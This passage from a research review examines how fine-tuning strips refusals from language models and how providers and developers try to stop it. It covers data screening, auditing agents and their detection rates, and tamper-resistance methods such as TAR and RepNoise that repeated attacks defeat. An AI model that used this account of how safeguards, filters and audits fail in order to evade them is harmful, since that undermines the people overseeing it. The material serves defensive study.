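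When the models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples with those layers frozen, refusals again fell to almost nothing in all six, although a safety classifier rated fewer of the answers as unsafe. In Llama, the depth at which a replacement restored refusals moved up to layer 27 or 28, because training had weakened refusals through the layers that were not frozen. Finding the layers where refusals can be restored is therefore not enough to determine which layers to freeze to protect them.

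Freezing did help when harmful examples made up only 5% of the training data. The frozen Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. Lee and colleagues see freezing as useful for a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but not against someone who can choose how many to include.

### Businesses that weaken refusals by accident

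A law firm that has fine-tuned a model will check whether the contracts are better, but it has little reason to ask for malware, so it may never notice that the model has become more willing to write it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* concludes that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are deploying a less safe model. In a 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues imagined a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students and relies only on the original safety training. Its users could get harmful answers unrelated to schoolwork, and the company could be liable.

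The damage from fine-tuning exists only in the customer's version, so the original developer may be unable to help. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *SafeTune* that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair it.

It is less clear how often businesses run into this, and results for specialised models are mixed. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 general and specialised models against professional codes for doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Strong general models met basic expectations, while specialised ones often failed. This comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from other differences between the models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, isolates that effect better by comparing two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. The safety score fell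 from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

A larger set of pairs showed no such pattern. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models gave unsafe answers less often, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. Whether a medical model was safer often depended on who had tuned it. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe.

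Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used LoRA to tune three small models for health care, law and finance. In the models that already had safety training, the share of harmful requests answered rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma 2 tuned on medical questions.

The training method probably explains part of the disagreement. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the standard Llama 3.1 8B chat model answered 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 75.4% after all its weights were trained on 100 harmless examples. With LoRA instead, the rate fell to 2.4%. LoRA's advantage shrank with more data, and after 5,000 examples Llama answered 44.8% of harmful requests. The same training raised Qwen 2.5 7B's rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

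Carefully selecting the training data does not reliably preserve refusals either. Guo and colleagues chose harmless examples whose updates conflicted least with refusal, but Llama's rate of complying with harmful requests still rose above 50%.

A business therefore can't infer the safety of its own model from the average result for its field. It has to test the finished model, preferably with more than plain requests. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a public medical version of Llama 2. It complied with none of 100 plain harmful requests, but with 31% under an automated attack. The researchers were able to strengthen its refusals without retraining it.

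### Compliance and competence

A model that answers a harmful request may answer it badly. Malware it writes may not run, and the fine-tuning that removed its refusals may also have damaged its ability to write working code. If so, the harmfulness rates in these studies overstate the danger.

Some of the measurements count incompetent replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often replied to the unsafe ones with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved, so a study that stopped after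 the second pass would have reported a greater loss. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had begun.

Counting refusals by their wording creates other errors. Paramkusham's scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but Llama 3.2 used curly ones, so the program missed those refusals and made the model look several times more compliant than it was. Lee and colleagues scored refusal and safety separately. In 92% of the cases where the two scores disagreed, the classifier rated the answer safe even though it contained no recognisable refusal. For example, a model can explain the legal risks of a request without refusing it or giving any dangerous detail.

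Guo and colleagues measured both harmful answers and general knowledge, so their results test the objection more directly. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on harmless examples. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
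| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The objection holds for the third row. A model that barely beats guessing would be a poor source of technical help, however readily it answered. Even the run with 100 examples removed almost a third of the model's margin over guessing. Guo and colleagues call this loss of ability mild, which is perhaps an understatement. A business that saw such a drop would probably discard the model.

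The last row is more worrying because the model answered harmful requests about seven times as often as before and lost only 3.3 points on MMLU. A business could easily accept that loss in exchange for better performance in its own field, and a check of general ability would give it little warning that refusals had weakened. Lermen and colleagues likewise showed that deliberate training can remove refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without an obvious loss of general ability.

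MMLU can show that a model has kept its general knowledge, but not that its instructions for a harmful task would work. Removing refusals adds no expertise, so the model's existing ability limits how useful its answers can be. That limit is fairly low for the small models in most of these experiments. A far more capable model could give much more useful answers once its refusals were removed, but Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models lose them as easily.

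## What a provider can control when customers fine-tune through an API

A law firm that fine-tunes a hosted model may never notice if the model starts answering requests it used to refuse. The provider has several chances to notice, because it has the original model, the firm's data and the fine-tuned model, and it runs the fine-tuned model for the firm's lawyers. The provider can reject the firm or its data, change how the training works, test or repair the model, and switch it off later.

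### The stages of a job

A provider can check a customer's identity before allowing fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, the company opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model, to verified organisations in 2025. Verification may deter someone who doesn't want their name attached to a job, and it makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another account, but it doesn't tell the provider anything about the training data.

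The customer then uploads examples. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten and recommends starting with 50. A handful of harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, so the provider can't assume a small file is harmless.

The provider can then screen the training data automatically. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ran customers' data through its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and through a second system built on GPT-4. Microsoft, which also sells fine-tuning, stops a job if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. It tells the customer which categories of harm it found and doesn't charge for the failed job.

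Screening can catch openly harmful examples, including ones that a careless customer left in by accident, but it also misses some harmful examples and rejects some harmless ones. The filter used in *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) missed 7.71% of harmful examples. At that rate, about 39 out of 500 would get through, which could be enough to do harm. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining what had triggered the block. Without seeing the file, outsiders can't tell whether that was a false alarm.

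The customer chooses the base model and the general method, but the provider controls the program that updates the weights, so it can add a defence to the training that the customer cannot remove. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, in case the final copy has merely memorised the examples. Each copy needs its own safety test because refusals can weaken and recover between passes.

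OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, which include hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. These tests can catch damage caused by harmless data, which screening the data would miss. They measure whether the model gives prohibited answers, not how much more skilled it has become at, for example, chemistry.

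The tests can also be unpredictable for customers. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one customer reported that a dataset that had earlier produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

Monitoring continues once the customer starts using the model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) said that the company kept running automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and watched how customers used them. Monitoring can catch misuse that begins after a model passes its tests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that when the company suspects abuse, it may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block an individual user. Blocking only the abusive user lets a business whose chatbot serves thousands of people keep its service. OpenAI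 may also restrict users whose biology or chemistry activity looks suspicious.

If all this fails, the provider can withdraw the model. That ends its use everywhere, because the customer never had the weights.

### Defences during training

*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) sorts defences by whether a provider applies them before, during or after the customer's training. A provider can build the first kind into weights that customers download, but a defence applied during training works only if the provider or a cooperative customer runs the training.

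The simplest safeguard is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. If training on contract drafting starts to weaken the model's refusals, the error on the safety examples rises and the training program adjusts the model to correct this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that plain mixing typically takes a large amount of safety data.

A provider can use fewer safety examples in fine-tuning if it adds a secret prefix of 150 random tokens to them. The model learns to associate the prefix with safe answers, and the provider later puts the same prefix in front of every request. The provider must control both training and use, since anyone who ran the model themselves could leave the prefix out. Another method, which requires no safety examples, is to remove the standing safety instructions from the prompt during fine-tuning and restore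 them when people use the model. This preserves refusals better than including the instructions throughout.

Huang and colleagues' method, Lisa, alternates between safety examples and the customer's data and limits how far the weights move in each phase. With f(w) as the error on the safety examples and h(w) as the error on the customer's examples, it makes these two quantities small in turn:

safety phase: f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_c‖²

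customer phase: h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_s‖²

Here w is the current weights, w_c the weights at the end of the last customer phase, and w_s the weights at the end of the last safety phase. The second term is a penalty proportional to the square of the distance moved, and ρ sets the penalty's strength.

The penalty is there because safety training uses the provider's computing time on every job, so the provider will want to do little of it. When Huang and colleagues spent 100 steps on safety for every 900 on the customer's data, the weights drifted a long way during the customer phases and the model lost much of what it had learned in the safety phases.

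In the main test of Lisa, the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model their own safety training, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The intended task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 51.6% of malicious requests. Plain mixing reduced this to 43.9%, alternation without the penalty to 49.0%, and Lisa to 40.2%. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, at 94.8% with Lisa and 95.0% without a defence.

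Lisa's 40.2% is still poor for a commercial product, but the model was already weak. It gave harmful answers to 34.6% of the requests even after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, so Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the increase that the harmful examples caused.

Usefulness fell more on school mathematics problems. Lisa cut Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 52.3% to 36.8%, but the share of problems solved fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. The share solved also fell in OPT, an older and smaller model, from 6.6% to 2.4%, but rose in Mistral 7B from 24.3% to 28.0%. Running 1,000 steps with Lisa took only 8.3% longer than with ordinary fine-tuning.

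Lisa and a data filter also worked better together than either did alone. When half of the customer's examples were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 46.2% of requests without any defence, about 41% with either the filter or Lisa, and 33.7% with both.

Longer training can weaken such defences. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some existing methods failed by the fifth pass through a mixture of harmful and harmless data, while its own method held for 50 passes. A provider can cap the number of passes a customer can order.

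### Repairs after training

A provider can also let the training run as usual and correct the weights afterwards. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, did this by comparing a model's chat version with its base version. For each matrix they calculated

V = W_chat − W_base

which records how the developer's later training changed the weights. If ΔW is the correction that the customer's LoRA training produced, Safe LoRA replaces it with

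CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying by C keeps more of the customer's correction in directions where the developer's training changed the weights a lot, and less of it elsewhere. The method compares ΔW with CΔW in each layer and makes the replacement only where the two point in sufficiently different directions. It needs no safety examples and no further training, but V includes everything the chat version learned after pretraining, not only its refusals.

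The researchers compared Safe LoRA with safety examples and the secret prefix on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In the table, "mixed data" means 1,000 examples of summarising conversations plus 100 harmful examples, and "harmless data" means about 50,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 scored harmfulness from 1 (safe) to 5.

| Treatment | Harmfulness, mixed data | Summary score, mixed data | Harmfulness, harmless data |
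|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.06 | 34.0% | 1.06 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 2.63 | 50.7% | 2.25 |
| Safety examples added | 1.32 | 50.2% | 2.04 |
| Secret prefix | 1.48 | 49.9% | 2.56 |
| Safe LoRA | 1.30 | 49.8% | 1.09 |

On mixed data, all three defences prevented most of the damage and kept nearly all the improvement in summarising. Safe LoRA had to alter only about 11% of the layers. On harmless data, Safe LoRA appears far better than the other two, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. Hsu and colleagues used ten safety examples in every experiment, a tenth of the size of the harmful set. Among 50,000 examples, that is one in 5,000, whereas the developers of that method had used 3%, which would be about 1,500 here.

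Safe LoRA did less well on Llama 3, where it had to alter about 35% of the layers. On mixed data it lowered harmfulness from 1.65 to 1.27, and the added safety examples lowered it to 1.24.

When the customer's data consisted only of 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA altered every layer and reduced Llama 2's harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.06. The model's general quality also returned almost exactly to its original level, so Safe LoRA had probably undone most of the fine-tuning. That is acceptable when the job is malicious, but a legitimate customer would object to losing the training they paid for.

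In November 2026, Chhabra and colleagues published the repair they had used on the medical version of Llama 2, which they call SPECTRA. It strengthens the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. The researchers run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and find the part of a weight matrix W that is most active on them, which they write as W̃. They then change the matrix to

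W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

where r is the original model's refusal direction and α sets the strength of the change. For any input, this measures how much of W̃'s output already points towards refusal and adds more in the same direction. A harmful request should activate W̃ strongly and get a large push, while a question about drug dosages should get almost none.

Taking the direction r from the original model was important. In a simpler version of the method, which used all of W, an automated attack succeeded on 4% of harmful requests when r came from the original model, compared with 25% when it came from the fine-tuned model and 31% with no repair.

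The full method worked unevenly across five specialised models. Before the repair, a finance version of Google's Gemma 2 answered 21% of plain harmful requests and 71.8% of harmful questions about finance. Afterwards, it answered 0% and 7.0%. In a finance version of Llama 2, the repair lowered the rate for harmful finance questions only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and an automated attack still succeeded 47% of the time, down from 62%.

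Strengthening refusals could easily have made the models refuse ordinary questions, so Chhabra and colleagues tested them with 1,000 harmless instructions. The refusal rate changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Scores on medical questions stayed the same. The finance version of Gemma lost five points on a reading test. Results in longer conversations rose for some models and fell for others, without a clear pattern.

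The researchers adjusted α and the size of W̃ separately for each model. A provider with thousands of customer models would have to automate that step. The experiments covered only two older base models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Looking at the whole job

Research has found inherent limits to screening training examples one at a time. A provider can respond by reviewing the whole fine-tuning job, examining the training data, the original model and the finished model together.

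*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data or get a summary of all of it, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a standard safety test, and adapt that test to what it had noticed in the data. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, running 20 audits of each version with each set of tools. All eight harmful versions had passed through OpenAI's own defences.

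The alarm threshold was set so that 1% of audits of harmless models would trigger an alarm. The agent then caught 1.4% of the harmful fine-tuning jobs by questioning the models alone, 19.4% with the standard safety test alone, and 23.1% by reading the training data alone. With all the tools, it caught 56.2%. Reading the data helps most when combined with the other tools, because the agent learns from it what to ask the finished model.

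The 56.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers ran 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. When they allowed none, the full set of tools caught only 6.2% of harmful jobs, while a smaller set, without the data summary or the ability to write and run code, still caught 45.3%. Some false alarms also occurred because the agent correctly detected that harmless training had weakened the model's refusals.

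Even if the false positive rate were reliably 1%, a large provider would have a lot of work. If customers submitted 100,000 jobs and 100 were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of those and also flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would be justified. A provider could hardly cancel every flagged job, but it could have staff review them.

The provider could also approve a doubtful model and monitor its use closely. In an audit, the provider has to guess how a customer will use a model, whereas monitoring shows the requests themselves, and a series of them may look suspicious even if no single one does. Egler and colleagues expect that monitoring could improve on their results but left it for later work. However, the provider may notice misuse only after the customer has received some harmful answers.

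### The rise and closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023. Training with three passes through a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI.

The company extended the service to GPT-4o on August 20, 2024, at $25 per million training tokens, so the same job would cost $7.50. One early customer, Cosine, used it to build a programming assistant that solved 30.1% of the tasks in the full SWE-bench, up from the previous record of 19.3%. In 2025, o4-mini became the first OpenAI reasoning model that customers could fine-tune. OpenAI reported that Accordance, a company working on tax and accounting, had improved performance by 40%.

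The service never caught up with OpenAI's newest models. The company's guides, among them OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, list nothing newer than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down its fine-tuning service and closed it to organisations that had never used it. From July 2, it also closed the service to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models stop running when their base models do, so those built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will run only until January 14, 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, which customers will have to steer with prompts.

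Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the shutdown to developers in terms of cost and demand, not safety. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompts are now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

Some people in the industry agree with the company's assessment. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and is too risky compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI, says a few specialised companies are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts and the software around the model.

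### Where customers can still fine-tune

Other providers have kept their services open. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. In both cases the provider runs the training, so it can use the same kinds of checks as OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) was offering reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in April, shortly before OpenAI announced its wind-down. The French developer Mistral opened fine-tuning of its models to customers in June 2024.

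Other companies rent out infrastructure for training open-weight models. Together AI advertises such a service, *Together Post-Training*, for Qwen, GLM and Kimi, three Chinese model families, and tells customers that they will own the result. Thinking Machines Lab launched a similar service, Tinker, in October 2025. A company that runs the training can screen data and test finished models much as OpenAI does, but a customer it turns away can download the same base model and train it elsewhere.

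## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

People who fine-tune downloaded weights on their own computers bypass a provider's checks, and a little fine-tuning is enough to undo refusal training. Researchers have therefore looked for training that a developer can do before release and that still limits the model after others have fine-tuned it. They call this property tamper resistance and often measure it by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands.

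Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it perfectly tamper-resistant, but would also ruin it. A fair test therefore has to measure both how much useful ability the safeguard removes and how much harmful ability fine-tuning restores.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning seems the natural candidate, because fine-tuning can't bring out knowledge that has gone. The simplest method, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on the unwanted material. It makes this quantity small:

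−L_forget(θ) + α·L_retain(θ)

L_forget is the model's prediction error on the text the developer wants it to forget, L_retain is its error on other text, and α sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training raises the first error while keeping the second low. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the activations in some of the model's layers when the model processes the unwanted text.

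Both methods can make a model fail a test on the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, examined whether the knowledge was still in the weights. They define removal strictly. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, so if unlearning has removed that date, the weights should look the same, apart from chance, as they would have if the true date had been 1949. In information theory terms, the weights and the answer then have zero mutual information.

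Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After making the model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on some and tested it on the rest. If the model then recalls the other dates, they must still have been in its weights.

Retraining recovered most of the unlearned facts. The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that left the model's other abilities nearly intact. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for historical dates, general knowledge and questions on hazardous subjects. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the historical dates, RMU could severely damage the model's other knowledge and still leave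 most of the dates recoverable.

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they taught a model random birthdays for made-up people and then had it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. They suspect that late fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so those changes are easier to reverse. Some studies test unlearning on facts added this way, which probably makes it look more thorough than it is on knowledge from pretraining, the kind a developer usually wants to remove.

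*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models took the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge close to hazardous subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70%. The eight methods lowered this to between 24% and 32%, so all of them appeared to work when tested without tampering. After the most effective tampering, seven of the eight models scored between 57% and 71%. None of the fine-tuning runs took more than 16 steps, and a single step raised six of the scores by more than 25 points.

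The exception was Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, which reached only 36%. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. Its written answers scored 0.12 out of 1, against 0.78 for the original model, and Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for that reason. All their unlearning results come from one base model.

### Making harmful training a bad investment

Gradient difference and RMU target the model as it is at release. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model to resist later harmful fine-tuning. They assumed that weights would eventually reach everyone, as those of Meta's first Llama model did when they leaked. They wanted harmful fine-tuning to require so much data or computing that a misuser would do as well to start from scratch, while the model stayed easy to adapt for legitimate purposes. They didn't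 expect to make harmful fine-tuning impossible.

Their method relies on meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will perform after further training. The program makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on the task to be blocked. It measures how well the copy has learned the task, then changes the original so that the next copy will learn it less well. In simplified form, the quantity to make small is

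L_good(θ) − L_bad(A(θ))

where A(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, L_bad the error on the blocked task and L_good the error on the tasks the model should keep.

In a small experiment with a model similar to BERT, an early language model, the method largely prevented fine-tuning the model to identify people's gender, while the model could still identify their profession. Training directly against the blocked task, without simulating the fine-tuning, did little to make that fine-tuning harder.

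This design makes the blocked task slow or expensive to learn, but despite its name, it doesn't have to break the model. SEAM, a method from 2025, is closer to literal self-destruction because it is meant to make harmful training damage the model's general ability. Someone who removed the safeguard would then have a model that complied with harmful requests but was no longer much use. This could work even if the harmful knowledge stayed in the weights, but only if the damage is hard to avoid and hard to repair.

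### Noise in place of information

Rosati and colleagues' representation noising, or RepNoise (2024), works on the activations inside the model. If the activations for a harmful request already carry most of the information needed to answer it, fine-tuning has little left to teach. RepNoise aims to destroy that information. The training program runs harmful questions and answers through the model, records the activations at each layer and changes the weights so that those activations look more like random noise. The objective comes down to

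L_keep(θ) + α·D(h_θ(x), noise)

Here h_θ(x) denotes the activations for a harmful text x, D measures how far their distribution is from that of random noise, and L_keep stands for the training that preserves everything else. If the activations for harmful text were random, they would contain no information about the text for later fine-tuning to use.

Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples (summarised in Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). The defence's developers acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break it.

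### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, combines an idea close to RepNoise with the simulated fine-tuning of self-destructing models. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which needn't be robust. Then the rehearsal starts. In each round the program takes the current model, picks an attack from a prepared set and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It calculates a penalty on the weights that result, and uses this to correct the weights from before the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds. The objective is

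λ₁·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_keep(θ)

where E is an average over the simulated attacks, L_TR is the penalty, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. L_keep combines the prediction error on harmless text with a charge for any drift in the activations on that text.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would alter the result of 64 further updates would take a great deal of computing. As a shortcut, TAR works out the best correction for the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

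The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded the model for a high error on the blocked task. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a large language model, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack and then fell, so an attacker who kept fine-tuning would have succeeded. This error has no upper limit, so a very large one early in the attack can satisfy the objective by itself. Tamirisa and colleagues replaced error with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Entropy has a maximum, which the model reaches when it treats every token as equally likely. With this penalty, the resistance eventually extended over the whole simulated attack.

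The researchers tested the finished models, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, against up to 26 variants of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives scores on the three parts of WMDP, in per cent. Scores after attacks are averages over all the variants.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
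| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU gave almost no lasting protection, while TAR's scores stayed fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, TAR lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 percentage points, even excluding subjects related to the one removed.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, a version trained to keep refusing complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. Before any attack, it also scored lower for conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

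### Repeating the tests

Qi and colleagues repeated the tests that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had run on their published protected models. For RepNoise, they used the same software, data and scoring method, except that they shuffled the training examples, and they ran each test five times. The published results fell within the range they observed. In several tests, however, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same training.

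TAR did no better. Three attacks that its developers had reported as failed or only partly successful were each repeated five times. At least one repeat of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the level before any unlearning. A single run of an attack is a poor test of safety because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

The results also depended on other details of the testing. Attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the developers' own. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when the researchers presented the questions differently and had people or GPT-4o identify the answers in its free-text responses. The model had received no further training, so much of the supposedly unlearned material was available to anyone who asked in another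 way. A newer version fixed this but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks. An average can mislead because someone misusing a model would choose the attack that works. TAR's headline result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach with one dataset. Its developers had found a type of attack that largely broke the defence, but it accounted for only two of the 28 and barely changed the average.

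The most damaging finding is that the two methods, which aim to remove information, can leave it in the weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on material that didn't contain the hazardous knowledge, that knowledge largely returned, and fine-tuning a RepNoise model on harmless examples brought back harmful answers. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can't restore knowledge that is no longer in the weights. Deeb and Roger had reached a similar result for RepNoise, recovering as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Qi and colleagues suspect that where TAR worked, it did so largely by making fine-tuning unstable.

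The claims for TAR have since become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that it resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they broke its resistance in runs of 1,000 steps. In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find the same pattern across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but in tests by other researchers, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps. Part of this apparent gap may come from the difference in units, because a step usually processes a batch of examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. The repeated tests of TAR are better evidence of a real gap because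 both figures are in steps.

### Nine kinds of tampering, 21 models

Earlier papers had each chosen their own attacks and scores, so nobody could say which defence was best. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common test. They applied nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with published defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result. A scoring program rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

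A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This limit addresses the objection that removing a model's refusals may also remove its competence. Without the limit, one attack made Qwen3-8B look harmful but cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score was between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the ordinary Llama 3, one of the few improvements among the five defended versions. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

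Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four of the defences, including Booster and SDD (self-degraded defense), left average harmfulness after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. SDD rests on much the same idea as SEAM, so its failure is some evidence against that approach, though SEAM itself wasn't tested. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two more defences severely damaged the Llama models' general knowledge, and attacks still restored most of the harmfulness.

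The evidence suggests that larger models are no harder to tamper with than small ones. In a shorter series of attempts, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

The benchmark measures a model's willingness to answer harmful requests, but TAR's developers designed TAR mainly to suppress knowledge. The benchmark therefore can't settle how well TAR does this, and the repeated tests by Qi and colleagues are better evidence.

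Some of the defences did better against a weaker attack. Booster simulates a single harmful update and trains the model so that such an update has less effect. Its developers designed it for a milder threat than the one in TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data, and tuned the defences against it. They then searched again for the most effective version of the weak attack. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama 3 chat model. Against the full-strength attack, all these models scored at least 0.82, tuned or not.

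### Longer rehearsals

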